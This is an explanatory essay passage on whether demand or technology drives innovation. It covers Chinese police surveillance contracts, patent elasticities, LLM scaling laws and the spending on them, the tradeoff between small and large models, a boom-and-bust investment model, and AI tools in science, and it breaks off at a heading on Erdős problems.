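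The results held up when the researchers counted only major releases, left out contracts from the heavily policed region of Xinjiang, and excluded companies selling to their home province. Companies that won police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other contracts. That estimate rests on few examples, since the researchers found only 176 export deals.

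Companies that never won a contract, but had their headquarters in places with unrest, released about 24 more programs over the next two years. The researchers see this as a sign that knowledge may have spread between companies, but the gain is hard to believe because it is more than twice that of the contract winners themselves. A more likely explanation is that unrest was more common in cities where the software industry was already growing. This problem affects the main results less because companies often sold to police forces in other cities, and because the weather-based estimates were similar.

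### Separating the money from the data

A police contract pays for engineers and computers, as demand-pull would suggest. It can also give a company video that it could not have bought anywhere else. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman describe the difference with two equations, which in simplified form are

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g)

where q_c and q_g are the amounts of commercial and government software a company produces, d_g is government data, d_p is private data, and s stands for other things that both products can share, such as tools for managing data. The last terms, n_c and n_g, are the staff and equipment assigned to each. The same d_g appears in both equations because a company can train a program on police video to follow a suspect between cameras, then adapt it to follow customers around a shop. Its engineers cannot work on both programs at once, so a contract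 might also reduce its commercial output.

To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers looked only at companies whose first contract was with the police, and grouped the contracts by the number of modern surveillance cameras per resident in the prefecture. Over three years, companies with contracts in camera-rich prefectures released 1.9 more commercial programs than those with contracts in camera-poor ones, an increase of 20 per cent on their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government programs, an increase of 52 per cent.

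Companies in camera-poor prefectures also released about 5.8 more commercial programs after their contracts, so the gain in camera-rich prefectures was about 7.7. The additional data would then account for about a quarter of that gain (1.9 out of 7.7). The other three-quarters cannot all be due to money, because even a police force with few cameras has some video, and a contract also gives a company experience and a better reputation.

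Prefectures with many cameras may differ in other ways, and the companies that won contracts there were older and had already produced more software. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for these company differences, as well as for the value of the contract, the wealth of the prefecture and the type of work. They left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might be especially valuable. They also tested subsidiaries whose parent groups had already won a contract, because these subsidiaries had less reputation to gain. The extra commercial software remained in each case.

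But the researchers never observed a police force handing over data. They counted its cameras and assumed that more cameras meant more data for the company. Some other evidence supports this assumption. Companies that had contracts with police forces with many cameras released more software for storing and transmitting data, which they would need if they had received a lot of it. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company also said in 2019 that government data was the largest source for companies like his.

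In the investment condition, a bigger market raises V for the company, while useful data raises p or lowers C. The police were both a customer and a supplier of part of the technology, so the growth in software after a contract is only partly a response to demand. Researchers who recorded only the contract and the later products would have counted all of that growth as demand-pull.

The Protein Data Bank had a similar effect on the study of proteins, but anyone could use it, whereas police video went only to companies with contracts. Beraja and colleagues warn that this could discourage new competitors. In a working-paper version of *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) added that a surveillance state's purchases may draw resources away from other work and infringe civil liberties, even if they promote economic growth.

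### How much invention grows with demand

The Chinese studies cannot show how much invention increases as a market grows, because a company either has a police contract or does not. Economists usually measure this increase with an elasticity, the percentage change in invention that goes with a 1 per cent change in demand.

Scherer estimated one from 15,112 patents issued to 443 American corporations in 1976 and 1977. His assistants read each patent and recorded which industries would use the invention. For production equipment, the result was

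P = a·I^0.686

where P is the number of patents on equipment for an industry, I is the industry's investment, and a is a constant. Suppose an industry that invests $100 million a year attracts 20 patents. An industry that invests $200 million should then attract

20 × 2^0.686 ≈ 32

Twice the investment is associated with 61 per cent more patents, or about 20 per cent fewer patents per dollar. Schmookler, by contrast, had found that patents rose roughly in proportion to investment.

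Scherer also found industries where demand had surprisingly little effect. Car assembly, car parts and steel invested heavily but attracted far fewer equipment patents than their spending would suggest. Industries where wages had risen fastest did not attract more patents either, although their firms had a strong reason to want labour-saving machines.

Scherer's figures cannot show that investment caused the inventions. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used a better test, the ageing of the American population. As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, the market for drugs used in middle age grew and the market for drugs used by young people shrank. New drugs could not have caused these changes, which depended on how many people had been born decades earlier. In 2004 Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1 per cent larger market led to about 4 per cent more new drugs, not counting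 generics. Pierre Dubois and three colleagues later put the figure at only 0.23 per cent.

Energy prices affect how much people will pay for technologies that save energy or provide new sources of it. In a 2002 study of American patents from 1970 to 1994, David Popp found that the long-run elasticity of energy patenting with respect to energy prices was about 0.35.

| Type of invention | Measure of demand | Elasticity | Effect of a 10 per cent increase |
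|---|---|---|---|
| Production equipment | Industry investment | 0.69 | 7 per cent |
| New drugs (Acemoglu and Linn) | Market size, from the age of the population | About 4 | About 46 per cent |
| New drugs (Dubois and colleagues) | Expected revenue | 0.23 | 2 per cent |
| Energy technologies | Energy prices | 0.35 | 3 per cent |

All four estimates are positive, but the two for drugs differ by a factor of about 17. Economists have much better evidence that demand affects invention than they have about how large the effect is. Popp's study was designed to measure the effect of demand, but it also found that inventors patented more when they had a larger stock of useful earlier patents to build on.

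### Whether this applies to unsolved problems

Chinese police forces were buying a method that already worked and was improving rapidly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests facial recognition programs by having them search for a person in a large collection of photographs. The best programs' failure rate fell from about 4 per cent of searches in 2014 to 0.2 per cent in 2018, mainly because developers had switched to the kind of neural network that had transformed image recognition after 2012. Police contracts may have helped some Chinese companies improve faster, but the new method came from research on general image recognition.

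Police forces that bought facial recognition earlier had less success with it. In 2001 the police in Tampa, Florida, connected it to cameras in a nightlife district to look for wanted people in the crowds. They gave up two years later, having made no arrests with it. Interest in the technology had grown sharply after the September 2001 attacks, so the project did not fail for lack of demand.

The number of products is also weak evidence of how difficult they were to invent. *AI-tocracy* acknowledges that most of the new programs were "micro-inventions", small improvements to an existing technology. It also reports more programs for recognising faces in video, which is harder than recognising them in still photographs, but companies could build those by extending the same method.

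Scherer's elasticity has a different limitation. The formula uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so he had to leave out the 31 of his 245 industries that had attracted no equipment patents. Some were probably just small, and his patent data covered less than a year. But an industry that badly needed a machine nobody knew how to build could also have been among those he left out.

Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study of vaccines comes closer to testing whether demand produces new solutions. American health policies had increased the expected profits from vaccines against certain diseases, for example by recommending vaccination for all infants. Companies responded by starting about two and a half times as many clinical trials of vaccines for those diseases. Finkelstein found no similar increase in earlier stages of research, which suggests companies were mostly testing vaccines they already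 had some idea how to make.

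## Large language models and the spending on them

OpenAI, an American AI laboratory founded in 2015, sold nothing until June 2020, when it released its first commercial product (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). By then it had built GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. By 2026, technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely to train and run models of the same family. The reasons for the spending had changed over those six years and had little in common with the reasons for building GPT-3.

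### OpenAI's reasons for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer that learned by predicting the next word of a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable values. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a "direct scale-up" of the first GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data. GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate a little without being trained for those tasks. Specialised programs did them far better, but OpenAI expected more computing and data to improve the results.

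The announcement names no customer, but it lists four likely uses: writing assistants, better conversational programs, translation learned without paired texts, and speech recognition. The first two describe much of what people later did with ChatGPT. The list leaves out programming, which became one of the uses companies pay most for.

OpenAI made a fuller argument for GPT-3 a year later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) starts from a weakness in the standard method, fine-tuning. A company that wanted to sort customer complaints, for example, would take a general language model and train it further on complaints that people had labelled. Each new task needed thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples. Fine-tuned models could also pick up accidental patterns in a narrow data set, so a high test score might exaggerate their ability.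 People, by contrast, can usually manage a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples.

GPT-2 had shown that a model could take instructions from the text a user typed, without further training, but it performed poorly, getting only 4 per cent of answers right on one test of factual questions. Brown and colleagues noted that the largest language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, and had improved with each increase. They thought the ability to learn from a few examples might also improve with size, so they built a model with 175 billion parameters to test this.

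GPT-3 answered 64 per cent of one set of trivia questions correctly when given only an instruction, and 71 per cent when also shown some examples. This was as good as any fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 was still weak at judging whether one statement followed from another. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. One participant compared the project to a particle accelerator experiment because it needed so many people with different skills.

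OpenAI built GPT-3 mainly because a trend suggested that a bigger model would be better. Fine-tuning did have problems, which can make GPT-3 look like a response to the failure of a simpler method. But fine-tuned models still held most of the records in 2020, and no customer was waiting for a replacement.

### What a scaling law predicts

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's researchers had turned that trend into a formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. Their measure of error, the loss, depends on the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) A model that typically gives the right word a probability of 10 per cent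 has a loss of about 2.3, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. With enough data, they found that

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters. For a model the size of GPT-2, the formula gives

(8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 2.30

and for one the size of GPT-3,

(8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.076 ≈ 1.60

So a model about 117 times as large should have a loss 30 per cent lower. The probability it typically assigns to the right word should rise from about 10 to about 20 per cent.

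The small exponent makes progress expensive. A second formula relates loss to training computation with an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation. For a backer with money, however, the regularity was as important as the cost. It amounted to a forecast that the present method would go on working, whereas Constant's presumptive anomaly is a forecast that the present method will fail. OpenAI could use it to estimate roughly how much improvement it could buy.

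Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's loss came close to the predicted curve, but the formulas had limits. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of them would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). They suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point, but warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about a third of that computation. GPT-4, released in 2023, used more than 20 times the 10,000 petaflop/s-days, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and it was much better than GPT-3.

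One reason was that researchers had changed how they divided computation between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model and only a little on more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model with 70 billion parameters that beat one with 280 billion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of the theory, accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. It also includes a minimum prediction error in the formula, because no model can fully predict what people will write next.

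None of these formulas includes a term for customer demand. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that further work was needed to find out whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks. Their work raised p, the chance that a larger model would predict text better, but did not estimate V.

### Buyers before and after ChatGPT

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it offered a general "text in, text out" service and asked users to help explore what the technology could do. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) said it hoped for products that were "hard to imagine today" and that it was selling the service to help pay for its research. This suggests technology-push, because a company responding to existing demand would not normally need to ask its customers what the product was for.

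Some companies took an interest after the technology had been built. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists eight that had tried the service before its launch, including Reddit, the study site Quizlet and the legal research company Casetext. The service was free for the first two months. OpenAI (2020) said in its announcement that Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 that the service had received tens of thousands of applications by September.

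Microsoft came closest to being an early buyer when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, before GPT-3 existed, but it was paying for a share of whatever OpenAI might invent. OpenAI also agreed to run its models on Microsoft's cloud computers. Companies already wanted better search, translation and customer service, and were buying smaller language models for those jobs, but there is no sign that any customer asked for a single enormous model to do all of them. Sales before ChatGPT were modest. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $28 million in 2022 and lost roughly $540 million.

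OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The company had built it by further training a descendant of GPT-3 to hold a conversation, using people's ratings of its answers. A million people signed up in five days, and the bank UBS estimated that 100 million used it in January 2023. Several of ChatGPT's developers told MIT Technology Review that the response had surprised them. Before the release, the history is about as clear a case of technology-push as any. Afterwards, demand was plain, and rival companies and investors were responding within weeks.

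### The slowdown in 2024 and the move to reasoning models

Until 2024, companies improved their models mainly by making pretraining bigger, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently left, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of its standard model, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

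The modest improvement was roughly in line with the scaling law. GPT-4 had used perhaps 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, which by the 2020 formula would cut the loss by 19 per cent. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much as GPT-4, which would cut it by 11 per cent. These models are far outside the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, so the percentages are only a guide. Pretraining still worked, but each further improvement had become too expensive for what it delivered.

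By then OpenAI had another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. To train one, researchers give a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust it so that it more often produces the kind of working that led to correct answers. In OpenAI's own tests on a hard mathematics exam for American school pupils, its standard model solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent.

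This extra training was cheap at first. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in 2025 and reported that the reasoning stage cost about $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for the underlying model. Neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries. OpenAI does not publish how much computation it uses for training, but Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5, released the previous month, had probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more by extending the reasoning stage on a smaller model than by paying for another very large pretraining run, and that competition left it little time to do both. Epoch expected later models to use more computation again once companies learned how to expand the reasoning stage.

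This episode does not fit the idea that large systems get built when simpler methods fail. The expensive method gave disappointing returns, and its replacement was cheaper to train but more expensive to use. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of working before a 300-token answer, then at GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million tokens, the answer alone would cost 0.3 cents, and the answer with its working 5.3 cents. The change moved much of the cost from building a model to running it, so companies still needed more data centres.

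OpenAI's researchers had also published work on checking a model's reasoning step by step in May 2023, well before the reports about Orion. Disappointment with Orion probably made OpenAI commit to reasoning models faster, but it did not prompt the company's initial interest in them.

### Capital expenditure, revenue and shortages

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $150 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2023, about $230 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. In February 2026 they announced plans to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year. These totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but data centres for AI account for most of the growth.

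Revenue from the models was much smaller and growing faster. Companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's run rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and $24 billion in the spring of 2026. Over the same few months, the run rate of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, rose from about $9 billion to $30 billion. Anthropic was then selling about $2.5 billion of services a month, and would take in $30 billion over a year only if sales held steady.

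If the equipment lasts five years on average, the 2025 spending works out to about $82 billion a year before electricity and staff. The two laboratories' combined run rate of $54 billion would not have covered that annual cost. The comparison is rough, since the same data centres also serve advertising, search and other cloud customers. The combined run rate had also almost doubled since December, so any such ratio goes out of date within months.

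Suppliers reported that they were short of capacity. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in stages because, according to its chief executive Sam Altman, it had run out of chips. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief said its cloud business would have grown faster if she had given it all the new chips, some of which went to Microsoft's own products and research. It is good evidence of demand when customers pay full price and still have to wait.

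Use of a free product is weaker evidence of demand than paid use, as ALPAC pointed out about translations in 1966. In February 2026 OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and 50 million subscribers, so about one user in 18 was paying. Many of the rest might stop using it if they had to pay, but OpenAI could still profit from them through advertising, as search engines do from their users.

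### Investors' expectations and suppliers' money

In March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 35 times its annual revenue at that spring's rate. That price makes sense only if revenue keeps growing for years and the company eventually makes a profit. The investors may be right, but their willingness to pay is evidence of the demand they expect, and it should not count as further evidence of current demand.

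Some of the money also came from companies that sell to the laboratories. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on the maker's chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. The arrangement becomes ordinary business if the laboratory's customers later pay enough to cover the chips. Otherwise, the chip maker has in effect traded its chips for shares that have lost their value.

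Several deals had this structure. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia said it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed data centres full of Nvidia's chips; it settled on $30 billion in early 2026. Nvidia's competitor AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing, in stages, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which promised to spend an additional $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that about 45 per cent of its $625 billion in signed but undelivered cloud business came from OpenAI.

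Suppliers have often lent money to customers, which is sensible when the customer is financially sound. But this lending makes the suppliers' order books a poor measure of demand from the models' end users. Those orders depend on OpenAI's future income, which depends on the users.

### Measured returns to businesses

Users' gains vary a great deal with the job. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff at a software company that introduced an assistant based on GPT-3. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least experienced gained around 30 per cent, and the most experienced hardly anything.

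In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with them. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, it found signs of a speed-up but could not measure it reliably, partly because many programmers did not want to work without AI. Their reluctance is evidence of demand, though the first experiment shows that people can like a tool that slows them down.

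Fewer gains had reached company accounts. In a survey that the consultancy McKinsey published in November 2025, 39 per cent of respondents reported any effect of AI on their organisation's profit, and most of those put it below 5 per cent. An international survey of almost 6,000 executives, which economists including Nicholas Bloom published in February 2026, found that more than 80 per cent had seen no effect on productivity or employment in three years. The executives expected gains over the following three. These results show that most firms had bought the models before they could measure a return. They do not show that the money was wasted, because firms often need years to reorganise around a new technology before it raises productivity.

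### Where smaller models and older methods do better

Several comparisons suggest that companies often turn to large models even where simpler methods have not failed.

In 2024 Predibase fine-tuned ten small language models on each of 31 tasks. The resulting 310 models scored on average about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4, and 224 of them beat it on their own task. Predibase sold fine-tuning services, and GPT-4 had received no extra training on the tasks. Later general models are much stronger. Still, the result shows how well a small model can do on a narrow task.

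Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that small models should handle most of the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Most of those steps are repetitive, such as filling in a form or choosing a tool. They examined three agent programs and judged that small models could take over between 40 and 70 per cent of the calls to large ones, at a tenth of the running cost or less. They based this estimate on what the calls required and did not rebuild the programs to test it.

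The strongest older method for making predictions from tables, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, is a set of decision trees. Each tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about a row in the table, and each new tree corrects errors from the earlier ones. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared such methods with neural networks on 45 data sets. The trees predicted more accurately on tables of about 10,000 rows and were faster. In 2025 another group reported in *Nature* that a transformer called TabPFN beat carefully tuned trees on tables of up to that size. But TabPFN's success is not a reason to use a general language model, because TabPFN is a small specialised model that learned from millions of artificial tables.

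Language models have an advantage when there are hardly any labelled examples. Stefan Hegselmann and colleagues tested this in 2023 by turning each row of a table into a sentence and prompting a language model for a prediction. The language model was competitive with tree-based models when only a handful of labelled rows were available, but the tree-based models caught up or overtook it as more were added.

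This is the advantage that Brown and colleagues had wanted from GPT-3, and it explains why a company may sensibly use a large model for a job that a small one does better. Let F be the cost of preparing a specialised model, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of each request to the large model and the specialised one. The specialised model pays for itself after

n = F / (c₁ − c₂)

requests. Suppose labelling the examples and paying an engineer comes to $20,000, the large model costs 1 cent a request and the small one 0.05 cents. The company then needs about 2.1 million requests before it saves anything. A bank that checks millions of transactions should prepare the small model, and an office that sorts a few hundred letters a week should not. In many ordinary jobs, then, the simpler method works perfectly well, and firms choose the large model because nobody has to prepare it.

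### A narrower range of methods

A simpler method can also lose ground because few people are working on it. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, searched 1.84 million papers in the public archive that most AI researchers use, sorted the AI papers by subject, and measured how varied the subjects were. One of their measures is high when two randomly chosen papers are likely to be about very different subjects.

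Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of AI research rose sharply after 2012 but stopped rising from about 2017, although the number of papers was growing faster than ever. Research that involved companies was less varied than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on neural networks, computer vision, language and specialised hardware, and wrote less about health, ethics and other AI methods. However, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley were also among the narrowest institutions in the study. The difference between companies and others was often too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers allowed for how much each organisation published.

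They explain the pattern partly by the supply of hardware. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had designed for video games, happened to suit neural networks. Their success then attracted money for more data, chips and training, which made neural networks more attractive still. A method that suits different hardware has to compete with that investment as well as with neural networks themselves. Cheap alternatives may therefore be missing because too little effort has gone into finding them.

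The study's data end in August 2020, before most of the spending, so they cannot show how the boom after ChatGPT affected research. Narrow research also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because people have a good reason to work on a method that keeps improving.

### Spending as a status signal

In 2026, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala argued that people choose expensive AI partly because the expense impresses others. Biologists and anthropologists describe costly displays of this kind as signals. At a potlatch, a feast among some Indigenous peoples of North America, a leader gave away or destroyed valuable goods, which only a rich and capable leader could afford to do.

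Chlipala argues that ambitious engineers gravitate towards famous hard problems because employers can judge work on them more easily than work on unfamiliar ones. This happens even where redesigning the system would remove the problem. For example, a warehouse could arrange its shelves so that robots need very little vision, but this wins less admiration than a robot that can see. The same applies to companies and their hardware, since few people can tell one chip from another but anyone can understand that a huge data centre cost a lot of money. Some technology companies have kept internal rankings of which engineers spend the most on AI tools.

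Chlipala accepts that the technology has solved hard problems and that the chips suit the method. He thinks this makes the display harder to notice.

An obvious objection to the potlatch comparison is that a potlatch produces only status, while spending on AI has produced measurable improvements. METR measured programming and similar tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was a few seconds for GPT-2, several minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Anthropic's best model in early 2025, and it has kept rising. The scaling laws also gave companies a quantitative, technical reason to buy more computing before the purchases could impress anybody.

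What OpenAI has done with its models is also hard to explain as display. It stopped publishing their size when it released GPT-4, and it replaced GPT-4.5, an especially expensive model, with a cheaper one. Data centres fit Chlipala's account better, because companies compete to announce how large their data centres will be. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive announced a plan at the White House to spend $500 billion on them.

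Chlipala did not claim that status explains all of the spending, and capability gains show that it does not. The gains do not show how much less firms would spend if outsiders could not see their purchases. A study could compare spending that outsiders can see with spending they cannot, but none appears to exist. The best evidence for Chlipala's view is the spending rankings, which reward engineers for the cost of their work regardless of the result.

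Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that investors want quick returns, which gives researchers a reason to exaggerate how new their work is and play down its faults. One of her examples is the Chinese company Baidu, which broke the rules of an image-recognition contest and used the inflated score in its marketing. She also considers driverless cars perhaps the most overhyped AI technology. The promises she quotes did fail, but paying passengers were riding in driverless taxis by the time she wrote, so exaggeration is a poor guide to whether a technology will eventually work.

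### A model of boom and bust

If investment responds to excitement as well as to sales, it may overshoot. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. An AI winter is a period in which funding collapses after a boom, as it did for expert systems at the end of the 1980s. For a single product, the model follows supply (x), unmet demand (y) and investment (z):

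change in x = bz − dx

change in y = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

change in z = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply at the rate b, and supply wears out at the rate d. Demand grows back at the rate r until it reaches the size of the market, u. The term αxy stands for sales, which happen when supply meets demand. Sales use up demand and attract new investment, and investment fades at the rate c.

Everything then depends on α, which measures how strongly supply and demand turn into sales and new investment. With the values that Roman and Bertolotti chose, the first threshold is

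α₀ = cd/(bu) = (0.05 × 0.05)/(0.025 × 100) = 0.001

Below 0.001, each unit of investment produces too few sales to attract another unit, and the product dies out. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, supply and demand settle down. Above that range, they keep cycling. A boom in investment floods the market, demand runs out, investment falls, and the cycle starts again once demand has recovered.

Roman and Bertolotti then connected ten technologies, each to five others on average. A technology's market grows when demand for its neighbours is high, at a rate σ that they call diffusion. When σ was 0.001, the system became steady. At 0.005 it produced irregular booms and busts, and two runs that began almost identically soon differed completely. Later booms were generally larger than earlier ones, and demand eventually fell to zero. In networks where a few technologies had most of the connections, this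 instability started at lower values of σ.

They recommend slower investment, open standards, and public research money that rises when private money falls. The advice to spread knowledge more widely fits poorly with the model, in which faster diffusion is one of the two causes of the chaos. They answer that openness would also weaken the dominant hubs, which makes the network steadier.

The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. The size of a market can grow but never shrink, and all the technologies share the same rates. Investment depends only on current sales, so the model leaves out prices, debt and investors' forecasts, although forecasts explain much of the money that went to OpenAI. Roman and Bertolotti chose their numbers to illustrate the possible patterns and did not fit them to any industry. Their evidence that the patterns occur in practice is a visual resemblance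 to less than four years of sales of NFTs, digital collectibles that boomed in 2021.

They say that a collapse is not inevitable, and that they have only described conditions that make one more likely. To apply those conditions to AI, someone would have to measure how quickly sales of AI services attract new investment, excluding investment that suppliers make in their own customers. Until then, nobody can tell from the model whether spending in 2026 is above or below the threshold.

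## General AI models applied to science and mathematics

Companies built general language models without any particular scientific problem in mind, and scientists then had to find out which problems the models could help with. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe the use of AI in science as "almost entirely technology-push". They think researchers should start from what their field needs.

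Pure mathematics is a good place to test the roles of demand-pull and technology-push, because it has many hard problems and almost no paying customers. AI companies still spent millions of dollars on it in 2026.

### The search for a battery electrolyte

Bisht and colleagues use the example of solid-state batteries, in which a solid replaces the liquid that carries lithium ions between the electrodes. The solid must conduct ions well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, withstand the battery's voltage and be practical to manufacture. No single number that a computer can easily calculate covers all of these requirements.

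Microsoft's MatterGen can propose new inorganic materials with whatever property a user specifies. If a user developing batteries asks for high conductivity, it will propose conductive materials, even if the main obstacle to selling the batteries is production cost. Someone who knows the field has to decide which obstacle matters most. Bisht and colleagues worry that researchers will pick whatever is easiest to measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary who relied on countable results to judge progress in the Vietnam War.

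The available data may also steer researchers towards familiar problems. Journals rarely publish failed experiments, so the published papers used to train a model contain little about the materials that laboratories have tried and abandoned. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on unpublished failures. The program was better than experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds.

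The battery example supports a less one-sided conclusion than the one drawn from it. Battery makers would pay well for a better electrolyte, so demand explains why people are looking for one, but the tool may influence which property they try to improve. Bisht and colleagues also mention another AI system, which proposed a drug for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People had chosen the disease before they used the system.

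### Output and variety in 41.3 million papers

Bisht and colleagues take their evidence about science as a whole from Hao and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which analyses 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less.

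Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify AI research from titles and abstracts. Another program placed each paper in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers then compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers were spread. The 4.63 per cent is therefore the difference in spread between the two groups, and does not mean that science as a whole has dropped that share of its topics.

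The difference in output is probably not all due to AI. A scientist in a large, well-funded laboratory is more likely to have colleagues who can program, and would probably publish more even without AI. The narrower range of topics is better evidence for technology-push, because AI research was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. But an area may have plenty of data because people cared enough to pay for it, as governments did with protein structures. Most of the papers appeared before general language models existed, so the study mainly covers more specialised programs.

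### The Genesis Mission and ARIA's AI scientists

Governments can try to correct this by naming the problems themselves. In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the US Department of Energy would combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges of national importance and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them.

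In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in investment and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The following February it published 26 challenges, including fusion power, the electricity grid and supplies of critical minerals. The government had decided to build an AI platform before the department listed these challenges, much as MITI cited social needs to justify a computer it already wanted to build, although the challenges are real needs and the department has a budget for them. A demonstration within 270 days could show that the platform worked, but would be very unlikely to show that it had solved a problem like fusion.

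Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, asked for proposals to build "AI scientists", systems that could propose a hypothesis, test it in a laboratory and use the result to plan the next experiment. It let applicants choose which problems to work on. ARIA chose 12 of 245 proposals and gave each team about £500,000 for nine months. The teams had to show that their systems could produce new findings, in subjects that included batteries and nanomaterials.

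ARIA's programme is technology-push by design, since the agency mainly wanted to know what the systems could do. It paid a modest sum for a better estimate of p in the investment condition before anyone committed more.

### Why mathematics suited the models

Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from much of their argument because feedback is much faster. Calculating whether a new material is stable can take hours, and making the material can take months. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that makes every step explicit enough for a computer to check. Lean accepts the proof or reports an error, often within seconds. Mathematics suits reasoning models unusually well because they learn from problems whose answers a computer can check.

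According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI also expanded its work on open problems after its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. This supports Bisht and colleagues' description of technology-push, because the company already had the tool and was looking for problems hard enough to test it.

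### Epoch's test on 68 Erdős problems

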